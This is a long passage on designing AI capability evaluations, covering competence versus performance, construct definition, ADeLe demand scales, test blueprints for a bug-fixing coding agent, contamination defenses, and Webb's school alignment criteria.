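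Ten copies of one agent are likely to share the same blind spots, so the same mistake may appear in every part of the code they work on. In a team of ten programmers, one may catch what another missed because their blind spots differ.

### Competence, performance and trying

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand how the question is worded. Models can fail for similar reasons. Van Duijn and colleagues mention models that can't answer in the format a test demands, even though they assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong ones.

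One way to allow for this is to say that a model can do X if it does X reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning hold this view, and they consider it too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would give the right answer every time without adding the numbers.

Their own account adds a condition: a model can do X if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do X. They put "tries" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have intentions. They mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X. They propose to test this by changing the input. A model that is adding should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The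 model that was told to output 57 would still output 57 after the first change, so it wasn't trying to add.

An evaluator who follows this account discards the outputs that weren't attempts and measures how often the rest succeed. For example, a model might refuse 40 out of 100 questions about toxins and answer 54 of the other 60 correctly. It is right on 54 percent of all questions but 90 percent of those it attempted, and the second figure matters if users might find a way around the refusals. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries and leaves its ability in place. Getting a system to make a real attempt is part of elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning it so that it shows what it can do.

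If a coding agent declined 40 out of 100 bugs, fixed 54 and tried but failed to fix the other six, the firm would need to know both the number of fixes and the number of failed attempts. The fixes show how much work the agent would save, and the failed attempts could put bad changes into the code.

The notion of trying has several difficulties, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. In translation, almost any change to the input should change the output, so there may be no irrelevant change to test with. Behavior alone may not show which explanation is best, so researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings. Another difficulty is a model that never tries to produce hate speech, whatever anyone does. Most people would say it had lost the ability, but it might still succeed if it tried, and Harding and Sharadin aren't sure there is a definite answer about whether it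 would.

If evaluators can dismiss failures as non-attempts after seeing them, they can make almost any model look capable. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and they treat a high success rate as weaker evidence when the model made few attempts.

### Bias against unfamiliar systems

People often read human qualities into a model's output too easily. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that evaluators also make the opposite mistake in two ways. Evaluators may conclude from a failure that the model lacks an ability when something incidental got in its way. For instance, experimenters may give human participants instructions and practice trials but give the model only the question. Evaluators may also dismiss a success because the model used a method that humans wouldn't.

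Arithmetic is an example of a task that language models do in an unfamiliar way. According to van Duijn and colleagues, researchers found that the models use many rules of thumb, each for a narrow pattern of numbers. That alone doesn't show that the models can't do arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about Kevin, arguing that if he uses a shortcut that gives the right verdict on every vase, it seems fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

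A model's method matters when it fails on some of the cases the target covers. van Duijn and colleagues describe models that other researchers had trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did far worse when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. They were competent if the target is to predict ordinary taxi routes, but not if it includes getting around a closed street. A test made up of ordinary rides would have missed this failure.

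In their work on potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues warn against crediting a model with a whole concept because it answered a few questions that would be enough to show that a person understood it. Millière and Rathkopf object to ruling out competence because a system works differently from people. The two positions are compatible, and an evaluator can accept both by testing more widely before concluding that a model has or lacks a competence.

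### Teaching to the test

The contrast with education is imperfect because models also learn, both in training and from examples in a prompt. An agent with memory can also carry lessons from one test item to the next. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt partly serve to get the model to try the right task, whereas having it reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. An evaluator who supplies either is doing something close to teaching. That is fine if users will do the same, but otherwise the score will probably overstate how well the system will work for them.

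Some developers use test results to decide what to train a model on. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a method that groups test items by shared features, looks for groups on which a model is consistently weak, and uses these to guide changes to its training data. The method doesn't rely on a single failed item, because the failure may be due to chance, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

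A problem arises when the developer reports the next score on the same benchmark as evidence of ability. Carro and colleagues quote Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This needn't happen if the only way to raise the score is to improve the capability itself. But if a popular "coding" benchmark contains only short Python functions, developers will make their models better at writing short Python functions and may neglect debugging. This is the backwash Biggs described in classrooms, occurring in a company. Whoever publishes an influential benchmark is in effect writing a learning objective for the industry, and should check it as carefully as a teacher would. For hazardous abilities, the same effect is a reason not to publish the items at all.

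Much of constructive alignment still applies to someone who only evaluates. Under Biggs's rule about verbs, if the target is to repair code, the system has to repair some code and the scoring has to check the repair. The developer does the teaching, usually out of the evaluator's sight. But an evaluation target needs more detail than Biggs's objectives did. He could write an objective around a single verb because his readers knew who the students were, what the course had covered and what any adult can do. "The agent can fix small Python bugs" has a good verb, but it leaves out which version of the agent is meant, which tools it has and how often it has to succeed.

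## Writing the target capability so that it can be tested

Many evaluations name their target in a word or two, and "mathematical reasoning" is a common example. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, uses it to illustrate a claim that often doesn't match the measurement. The benchmark usually records only how accurately a model answers math problems. A model could answer them by working each one out or by recalling similar ones, and the phrase doesn't specify whether recall should count.

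### From a word to a measurement

Social scientists have the same trouble with words such as "democracy" and "ideology", which people define differently and which name things nobody can observe directly. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2001 framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier. The framework separates four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, and the systematized concept is one explicit definition taken from it. The measurement instrument is the procedure for applying that definition, including guidelines and scoring rules, and the measurements are its results.

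Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To narrow it, an evaluator picks certain groups, such as women and people over 40, and a definition, such as text that has dehumanizing associations or threatens people's sense of dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about which sentences fit, so the evaluator names patterns that a reader can find in the text, such as a sentence that equates a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output, and the sum of the counts is the amount of demeaning text. The evaluator builds the instrument only after defining these indicators, by choosing annotators, writing guidelines for them and running pilot studies. The annotators then produce the measurements by applying the guidelines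 to a sample of the system's outputs.

People can dispute this definition, for example because adding up the counts rates two mild comparisons as worse than one vicious one. But because the rule is written into the definition, a member of one of the groups can object to it without reading any scoring code. This is why Wallach and colleagues want to separate arguments about what to measure from arguments about how well an instrument measures it.

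The right definition also depends on who is asking. Branford and Kraft point out in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking. AI researchers often don't make this choice. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis observed in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) that they seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. In the review of 445 benchmarks, more than half had a contested definition or none. If the scores of such a benchmark look wrong, nobody can tell whether to repair the items or rethink the target.

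At the firm with the coding agent, the background concept is something like "good at fixing bugs". A support manager may take this to mean that customers stop complaining, and a security officer that a patch introduces no new vulnerability. The firm has to decide which meanings belong in the target before anyone collects bugs. It may have to revisit this decision later, because evaluators often have to revise a definition for reasons of cost and feasibility once they start building the instrument.

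### What a complete target names

A target that is ready for testing names the system, the task, the conditions, the level of success, what it excludes, and the decision that the result will serve. The agency that wanted translations of rental contracts could write:

"Our translation service, with its default settings and no human help, turns a typed Portuguese residential lease of up to ten pages into English, and keeps every duty, sum and deadline in at least 98 of 100 leases. The target excludes commercial leases and handwritten notes. We will use the result to decide whether tenants can rely on a translation that no lawyer has checked."

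The agency needs new evidence if tenants start sending phone photos instead of typed files, because the conditions have changed. If a lawyer will check every translation after all, the decision has changed, and a service that gets 85 leases right might be good enough.

The conditions take more work to write for an agent, because an agent uses tools and needs time to act. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to classify papers that introduced or updated benchmarks, and found that a growing share tested agents, from 9.0 percent in January to August 2024 to 28.3 percent in the same months of 2026.

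The level of success a target should require depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 90 percent accuracy, which may be enough to assist a person but not to work alone. The comment adds that failures differ in severity. Returning a result in the wrong format lowers an agent's accuracy as much as deleting a production database does. A target for unsupervised work therefore has to specify which failures matter most and how many the user can accept.

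NIST's draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests of language models, AI 800-2, recommend much of this. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft advises evaluators to specify the intended use of the measurements and the capability or construct behind them, and to document whether a benchmark measures that construct directly or only serves as a proxy. The Princeton comment also quotes the draft's point that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior" instead of the average.

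*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the fullest official account of a "measurement construct". The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing. They should then define the construct precisely and in terms of what they will observe, state its scope and exclusions, and find out whether it has components. If it does, they should measure the components separately, or at least make sure that one doesn't distort the measurement of another.

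For each existing benchmark, the network wants evaluators to record whether it measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. For the firm, a set of its own bug reports would be a direct measure, and a set of short Python puzzles would only be related. Either kind of benchmark could also be a predictor if its scores had forecast how often developers later had to undo an agent's changes. Each relation needs different evidence. A direct measure has to cover the range of relevant tasks, while an evaluator who relies on a related benchmark has to argue for its connection to the construct.

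The network's list omits the level of success, and its example of a construct, "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions", doesn't specify one. This is a gap for anyone making a deployment decision. The document gives a useful warning that automatic scoring can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score. An evaluator who has already written down the target will at least notice when this happens.

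### A trait or a domain of tasks

Wallach and colleagues require a definition to specify whether the concept causes what people observe or is defined by it. The two kinds of concept need different tests. If an evaluator thinks a model solves puzzles because it reasons well, the evaluator is treating reasoning as a trait, an underlying property that explains performance on many tasks. But a manager who says an agent can fix the firm's bugs may mean only that it fixes most of them. The target is then a defined domain of tasks, and the evaluator samples test items from it.

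A trait is an attractive target because conclusions about it can apply to tasks outside the test. Evaluators cannot test a general-purpose model on everything its users will ask, and they have no list of future tasks to sample from. If one ability underlies success at proofs, contracts and timetables, measuring it on some of these helps predict performance on the others. It could also explain failures that would otherwise look unrelated. For hazardous abilities, a trait may be the only workable target, because the misuse that worries a developer may not have happened yet, so there are no cases to sample.

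A claim about a trait needs evidence that the trait exists. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes each score as a mixture of signal from the trait being measured (the construct) and errors from other sources, such as a confusingly worded question. Several measures of one construct should share the signal but not the errors. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should therefore correlate across models (convergent validity), and correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). If all the benchmarks correlate about equally, the evaluator may have measured a general ability to do well on benchmarks and has little reason to call it mathematical ability.

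Attempts to find the traits of language models by analysing benchmark scores have given conflicting results. The ADeLe Team, which works on a different method, compares three such analyses, which found three, two and one underlying factors. The usual technique, factor analysis, looks for a few hidden variables that account for the differences between test takers, so it can't detect an ability that all the tested models share or one that they all lack. Human abilities vary in much the same way from one generation to the next, but a new generation of models can change which abilities vary, and therefore which factors the analysis finds.

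Domain targets avoid this problem because they don't require a theory of what goes on inside the system. The evaluator specifies a population of tasks, draws items from it at random, and uses ordinary statistics to generalize to the rest. Suppose the firm draws 100 bug reports from the several thousand it received last year, and the agent fixes 80. The firm can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the agent would have fixed between about 72 and 88 percent of all the bugs reported that year. In its report AI 800-3, NIST similarly separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions.

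The conclusion applies only within the domain, so it doesn't cover another firm's bugs, and it covers next year's bugs only if they resemble last year's. It also doesn't explain the failures or show where they will occur. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) mentions a model that averaged 79.8 percent on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. That average gives the same forecast for the easiest problem as for the hardest, and it poorly predicts the model's results on other mathematics benchmarks.

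A domain is the better choice for the firm, because the firm wants to delegate one recurring type of work, has records of that work, and doesn't need to know whether the agent "reasons". A government that wants to know what a new model might make possible has no such records, so it will probably have to rely on traits and accept weaker evidence.

### Bloom's levels as a scale of difficulty

Either kind of target should say how difficult the tasks are. An agent that fixes 80 percent of misspelled variable names is much less useful than one that fixes 80 percent of timing faults. Educators often use the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy for this, but the levels rank kinds of thinking, which is not quite the same as difficulty. Even for people, recalling an obscure treaty can be harder than analyzing a simple argument.

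In *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) built test items from professional guidelines on teaching, diet and caregiving. A language model extracted recommended practices from the guidelines, and experts checked them. For each practice, a model wrote short scenarios in which somebody fails to follow it, without naming it. In one, an instructor takes weeks to return grades, which breaks the rule about timely feedback. Experts reviewed 150 scenarios and found 96 percent acceptable. Each scenario became a multiple-choice question in four versions, which gave about 20,000 questions per field.

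| Level | What the question asks | What the options contain |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Which practice did the person break? | The practices in their original wording |
| Understand | Which practice explains the problem? | A cause and its effect |
| Apply | Which practice would help next time? | An action to take |
| Analyze | Which practice fits best, compared with the others? | The pros and cons of each practice |

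All four versions share a scenario, so the subject matter stays constant while the level changes. Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes did relatively better on Analyze questions and failed more often on Remember questions, the reverse of what a teacher would expect from the taxonomy.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this. The Remember version describes someone's conduct and asks which unnamed rule the person broke, which few teachers would call remembering. The options in the Analyze version list advantages and drawbacks, which also gives the model more information to work with. The result is therefore weak evidence that analysis is easier for models than recall, but better evidence that assigning a Bloom level to a question template doesn't determine how hard the question will be.

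Other work has found the expected order of difficulty. Chen and colleagues cite BloomAPR, a 2025 program repair benchmark on which systems based on language models did very well at memorization but struggled at the higher levels. So Bloom's levels only sometimes match the order of difficulty for models. They are still useful for checking that an item requires the kind of performance named in the target, as Biggs wanted, but an evaluator has to establish difficulty separately.

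The levels can also show what a test doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues left out the top two, "evaluate" and "create", because multiple-choice questions can't validly test them. If the target included writing a diet plan, the test would need another format.

### ADeLe

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces the single ladder with 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) wrote a rubric for each. Eleven scales cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, describe features that can make an item harder without demanding more knowledge or skill.

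Volume shows why these features need their own scales. Suppose a model gets simple additions right 95 percent of the time. If an item contains ten of them, all must be correct for credit, and the errors are independent, the model passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The item looks much harder than a single addition, though it requires no more mathematics. The atypicality scale is needed because a model may have memorized familiar items. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard the answer is to guess, on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

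Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, meaning that an item makes no demand, to 5+. The rubric describes each level and gives three examples of it. In a well-known puzzle about false beliefs, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the rubrics to each item, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's ratings. They collected 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings across the 18 scales.

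To profile a system, an evaluator runs it on these items and plots its success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the items at level 2 for logical reasoning, 70 percent at level 3 and 30 percent at level 4. If the evaluator defines ability as the level at which success falls to one half, the model's logical reasoning ability is about 3.5. A model whose ability just matches an item's demand would fail half the time, so anyone who needs reliable work needs a model whose ability is well above the demand of the task. The 18 abilities together make up the profile.

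Comparing a system's ability profile with an item's demands lets us predict whether the system will succeed and explain why. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales, in which a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the item requires 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2, and its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

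For more accurate forecasts, the ADeLe Team trains a small statistical model, called an assessor, on a system's past results. The assessor uses an item's demand levels and guessability to predict whether the system will succeed. The team reports how well this worked for 15 language models using AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the language model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

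| Items to predict | Lowest of the 15 models | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks the assessor had seen | 0.775 | 0.82 | 0.882 |
| Items from tasks it had not seen | 0.732 | 0.80 | 0.851 |

The small drop in the second row is the most impressive result, because a method that had only learned which tasks a model is good at would do much worse on new ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that their assessors predicted better than assessors that work directly from an item's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. These results are good evidence that levels written by people can order difficulty for models, at least when each scale measures one demand and length and familiarity have their own scales.

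The figures don't show that a model has these 18 abilities as traits. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of scales matters little as long as evaluators test how well they predict. If different sets of scales would predict about equally well, predicting well doesn't establish that any one set describes what happens inside the model. AUROC also measures only the order of the forecasts, so an assessor could rank items well and still greatly overestimate the chance of success on all of them.

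The 15 models are also old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, and the items were text questions, so the results don't show whether the scales would predict how well an agent works in a code repository. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have since come out and calls for new versions.

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the scales it was meant to measure with those it did measure, and calculated how far the two lists overlapped. The highest overlap was 40 percent, for SciBench. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including sets of LSAT and SAT questions. The standard is strict because it requires a minimum number of items at every level of a scale. A set of uniformly hard logic questions would not meet it, though such a set might suit an evaluator who only cares about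 hard logic.

### The target for the coding agent

The firm can now replace "good at fixing bugs" with a statement that it can test: given a bug report and a Python repository it has not seen before, with shell access and one hour, the agent removes the fault and breaks nothing else. (Shell access means that the agent can run commands on the computer.) Written out in full, the target has these parts:

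| Part | What the firm specifies |
|---|---|
| System | The agent with the model version, prompt and settings that the firm will use |
| Task | Change the code so that the fault in the report is gone |
| Conditions | An unseen Python repository, shell access, one hour, no human help |
| Level of success | Fault removed and nothing else broken, on the first attempt; harmful changes counted separately from unfixed bugs |
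| Excluded | New features, other languages, and any change to login or payment code |
| Decision | Whether the agent may merge small fixes without human review |

The firm can tell whether an old bug was "small" by looking up how many lines a developer changed, but nobody knows the size of the right fix for a new report until someone has found it. The permission therefore has to depend on something the firm can see before the merge, such as the size of the agent's own change, with larger changes sent to a reviewer. But an agent may write a small, wrong patch for a fault that needed a large repair, and that patch would be merged without review. The domain must therefore include reports of faults that turned out to need large repairs, even though the firm only wants to delegate small ones.

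"Breaks nothing else" is the hardest part to check. The firm's tests don't cover everything its customers use, so a patch can pass them all and still break an export that nobody thought to test. The firm should keep the stricter wording in the target, even though a program could score "passes the existing tests" automatically, and treat the tests as partial evidence.

The firm also has to describe how difficult the bugs are. It could record how long a developer took to fix each one, how many files the repair touched and how clearly the report described the fault. It should keep these measures separate, as ADeLe does with its scales, because a one-line repair may take a day to find and a long one may only repeat a trivial edit in thirty places. The firm can then draw up a blueprint, a table that sets how many test items cover each part and level of the target.

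## Building items that call on the target and little else

The firm has several thousand old bug reports and can test the agent on about a hundred of them. If a developer picks the hundred by hand, most will probably have clear steps for reproducing the fault, because somebody has to recreate a fault before it can become a test item. Customers often send much less helpful reports. A blueprint guards against this skew by fixing the mix of items before anyone collects them.

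### The blueprint

Suppose the firm's records show that 50 percent of last year's faults were in the program's logic, such as a wrong calculation. Another 30 percent were in the interface, such as a button that did nothing, and 20 percent were in data handling, such as an import that lost rows. About 60 percent of the reports were complete, meaning that they gave the steps, the expected result and any error message. The other 40 percent left something out. A blueprint for 100 items then looks like this:

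| Fault type | Complete report | Incomplete report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Interface | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Data handling | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each cell is a product; for example, 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 for logic faults with complete reports. Multiplying this way assumes reports are equally complete for every type of fault. If customers who report lost rows usually forget to attach the file, the firm should count the reports in each cell instead.

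The mix can change the result a great deal. Suppose the agent fixes 90 percent of the bugs with complete reports and 50 percent of the others. On a hand-picked pool in which 90 percent of the reports are complete, and on the blueprint, it would score

hand-picked pool: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

blueprint: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

The same agent's scores on the two tests differ by 12 points, even though every item may be sound. A manager who wanted at least 80 percent would approve the agent after one test and reject it after the other.

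To fill a cell, the firm should draw reports at random from that part of its records, including reports of faults that turned out to need large repairs. It should use the text the customer first sent, because developers often add missing steps to a report once they understand the fault, and the agent would then get a more complete report than the developer had.

A test of 100 items gives only a rough estimate for a small cell. If the agent fixes six of the eight data-handling bugs with incomplete reports, its real success rate on such bugs could be anywhere from about 41 to 93 percent. A manager who cares about that cell needs more items in it, and the firm then has to give each of those items less weight in the total to keep the overall mix right.

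Blueprints are routine in school testing. According to Forte (2017), in *Evaluating Alignment in Large-Scale Standards-Based Assessment Systems*, US federal reviewers expect each state to have blueprints detailed enough to guide the construction of its tests. Some AI benchmarks now start from a similar plan. In *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) planned 34 recall, 33 conceptual and 33 applied questions for each of the 12 areas of the American middle school science standards. A language model wrote the questions. Programs removed near-duplicates and questions outside a set reading level, and three other models then checked each answer and its match to the standard.

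The finished set had 1,078 questions instead of the planned 1,200. About 19 percent of the planned recall questions were missing, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the other two kinds. Filters can thus change the mix of questions that a blueprint sets, so designers should recount the questions in each cell after filtering. Filters can also miss bad items. Every remaining question had passed all three models' checks, but a human reviewer still found that the match to the standards was imperfect.

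### Writing an item and trying it out

To turn an old bug report into a test item, a developer has to restore the code to its state before the repair and confirm that the fault appears. This process can easily add difficulty unrelated to the target. The old code may need a package that the test computer can't download, or the scoring program may require a file format that nobody at the firm uses. A report may also mention "the Tuesday job", which every employee recognizes but the agent can't look up.

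For each obstacle, the firm can ask whether the agent would also meet it in real work. The missing package and the odd file format exist only in the test, so the firm should remove them. But if customers and staff will keep using the nickname "the Tuesday job", it is part of the work, and the firm can either leave it in the item or give the agent a glossary both in the test and in use.

Ambiguity needs more care, since 40 of the reports are incomplete on purpose. "The invoice total is wrong for some customers" leaves out a lot, but a developer can find the rounding error by reading the code. "The orders page sorts things strangely" may be impossible to resolve, because neither the report nor the code shows which order the customer wanted. If the scoring rule accepts only the order that a developer happened to choose last year, the agent has to guess. The firm should drop the item or accept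 any reasonable order. (Items that reject correct repairs have been a problem in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real software issues.)

The best check is to have experts solve the items. A developer who has never seen the original repair should get the same bug report, code and one-hour limit as the agent. If the developer succeeds, the item provides enough to solve it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the item may lack something essential or may just be difficult. Discarding every item that a developer failed would remove the hardest bugs and raise the agent's score, so a second developer should compare the report with the original repair and judge whether the report could have led a developer to that repair.

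Items can also be too easy for reasons unrelated to the target. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, calculate how much such a floor costs. They are concerned with tests of people who may use an AI assistant, where a candidate can simply hand in the assistant's answer, but the same calculation applies here. Let c be the success rate of the cheap strategy and P the success rate of the test taker. Compared with an item that has no floor, the item keeps only this share of its information about ability:

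1 − c/P

If doing nothing succeeds 38 percent of the time and an agent succeeds 76 percent of the time, the item has lost half its value. Peh and colleagues advise testers to measure this floor with the strongest low-effort strategy they can think of. For a repair item, the strategy might be a patch that hides the error message and leaves the fault in place, which is more likely to pass than no patch.

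### Item models

An item model is a template for making many test items. Peh and colleagues describe how educational testers divide its features into radicals, which change the difficulty, and incidentals, which should not. In a word problem about the price of a shirt after a discount, replacing the shirt with a kettle changes an incidental, and adding a second discount changes a radical. Items that differ only in incidentals are called isomorphs, and testers intend them to be interchangeable.

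The firm could write an item model for a common fault in which a date filter leaves out the last day of the period. The variable names are incidental, and so is whether the filter applies to invoices or hotel bookings. One radical is the number of files between the page that shows the wrong result and the line that causes it. Another is whether the bug report includes steps for reproducing the fault.

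Changing one radical at a time shows how much difficulty that radical adds. In the pool of 100 reports, the complete and incomplete reports describe different bugs, so a gap in success rates could come from the bugs. If the firm gives the agent the same bug twice, once with the steps and once without, any consistent difference in success rates comes from the report.

Designers have to test whether a feature is incidental. Models did worse on new problems that resembled those in GSM8K, so a change that looks harmless to a person may affect a model's performance. Radicals, the features meant to make an item hard, can fail too. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that many familiar ways of making a task hard no longer worked on a current model. They therefore want testers to measure an item's floor again whenever the model or the surface of the item changes.

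Suppose the agent reliably repairs the filter for invoices but fails on the one for bookings. If a developer would consider the two bugs identical, the firm should keep both items rather than remove one as faulty, because it has learned that the agent is unreliable in a way its staff would not expect.

Variants are a poor substitute for different bugs. Suppose the firm makes five variants from each of 20 templates. If the agent always succeeds or fails on all five together, the 100 items provide only 20 independent results, and the margin of error around a score of 80 percent is about 18 points instead of 8. Research on practical tests of people has similarly found that a dependable score needs many tasks, because success on one task only weakly predicts success on another.

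### Guarding against contamination

The firm's own unpublished bugs are a good defense against contamination, but outsiders can't check whether private items are fair. Peh and colleagues publish the specifications and the evidence of validity but withhold the questions and answer keys, as is usual for secure examinations. That is enough for many readers, though they still have to trust the examiner about the items. This hardly matters to a firm that only has to convince its own manager, but it is a serious drawback for a public benchmark. If the agent runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier also receives every item the first time the firm runs the test, so the firm needs a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the items or train on them.

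Private items can also become less useful with reuse, even if they never leak. If the engineers rerun the test on the same 100 bugs after every change to the prompt and keep the prompt with the best score, they will fit the prompt to those bugs. They should hold back some items for a final test and use them only once.

Fresh items are those written or discovered after the model's training data ends. A firm that receives several thousand bug reports a year has a steady supply, but it must prepare and check each new batch. A new batch may also be harder than the last, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent. The firm can tell the difference by running the old version of the agent on the new items as well. A recent bug also isn't always new to the model, since developers repeat the same mistakes, and an almost identical bug and its fix may already be public.

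A canary string is easy to add, but it works only if developers search their training data for it and exclude the files that contain it. It doesn't protect a question that somebody copies into a forum post without the string. It can also be used to check a model after training, because a model that completes the string from its first few characters was almost certainly trained on text that contains it. A model that can't complete the string may still have been trained on the questions.

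Designers can generate variants to replace items as fast as they leak, but they have to check that each variant has a correct answer and a suitable difficulty. A variant may also keep the idea behind the original solution, which gives an advantage to a model that memorized the original. When a language model writes the tasks, it may favor certain task types, difficulty levels or phrasings. Caban points out that raters could agree perfectly on how to score such a set even if it measured something other than the intended capability. Sorting the generated items into the cells of the blueprint would expose the most obvious imbalances.

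Preparing recent, unpublished bugs as test items is probably worth the firm's effort. It could use templates for cells where its records contain too few suitable cases, and add a canary string to the files in case they leak.

### How schools audit a finished test

A blueprint describes what the designers intended a test to cover. To find out what it does cover, schools ask people who did not write the test to match its items to the objectives. Norman Webb of the University of Wisconsin developed one of the most popular methods and explains his criteria in *Webb Alignment Criteria*. He calls a broad area such as geometry a standard, and the particular skills within it objectives. Reviewers first agree on how demanding each objective is. Then each reviewer independently matches every item to an objective and rates how demanding the item is.

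Webb uses four levels of demand: recall, skill or concept, strategic thinking, and extended thinking. Long tasks don't automatically get a high level. A student who measures a river's temperature every day for a month and graphs the results is working at the second level, because the work is repetitive. A student who has to account for several variables in a study of the river is working at the fourth.

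| Criterion | What reviewers check | Acceptable | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | Items for each standard | At least 6 | – |
| Depth of knowledge | Items at or above the level of their objective | At least 50% | 40–50% |
| Range of knowledge | Objectives with at least one item | At least 50% | 40–50% |
| Balance of representation | How evenly items are spread over the objectives they test | Index of 0.7 or more | 0.6–0.7 |

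The thresholds are conventions, and some are rather lenient. Webb chose six items because, on certain assumptions, two equivalent tests of that length would give about 63 percent of students the same verdict on whether they had mastered the standard. If each verdict were a coin toss, the figure would be 50 percent. He says a state would want more consistency if it reported results for each standard. The 50 percent rule for depth is meant to ensure that nobody can pass on easy items alone. If a student needs four correct answers out of six and three of the items are at the right level, at least one correct answer must come from those three.

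Hassler, Beech and DeMeester, in *A Study of the Alignment of Florida's Sunshine State Standards*, reprint the formula for the balance index from Webb's 2005 manual:

balance = 1 − ½ Σ |1/O − Iₖ/H|

Here O is the number of objectives that have at least one item, Iₖ is the number of items for objective k, and H is the total number of items. Suppose three objectives have one, one and four items. An even spread would give each objective a third of the items, but their shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. The differences add up to 2/3, and half of that is 1/3, so the index is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, which counts as weak. The amount subtracted from 1 is the share of items that would have to move to other objectives to make the spread even, in this case two out of six.

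The balance index leaves out objectives with no items, so a test with items for only one of 20 objectives would have a perfect balance of 1 but a range of 5 percent. A test with one item for each of 19 objectives and 20 items for the last would have a range of 100 percent but a balance only a little above 0.5. The manual therefore recommends reading range and balance together.

Forte criticizes the assumption that every part of a subject deserves equal weight, and suggests comparing the items with the proportions in the blueprint. The firm's blueprint, for example, has a balance of 0.82 on Webb's formula if its six cells are treated as objectives. The firm could raise this to almost 1 by putting 16 or 17 bugs in each cell, but the test would then resemble the firm's real work less.

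If the firm replaces 1/O in the formula with each cell's share in the blueprint, a pool that follows the blueprint exactly scores 1. The hand-picked pool, in which 90 percent of the reports are complete, scores 0.70 if its fault types are in the right proportions. That would just reach Webb's threshold, even though 30 of the pool's 100 items are in the wrong cells and it overstates the agent's performance by 12 points. The threshold is therefore too low for a test used to decide whether an agent works unreviewed. Since the firm chooses the items itself, it can require every cell to match the blueprint.

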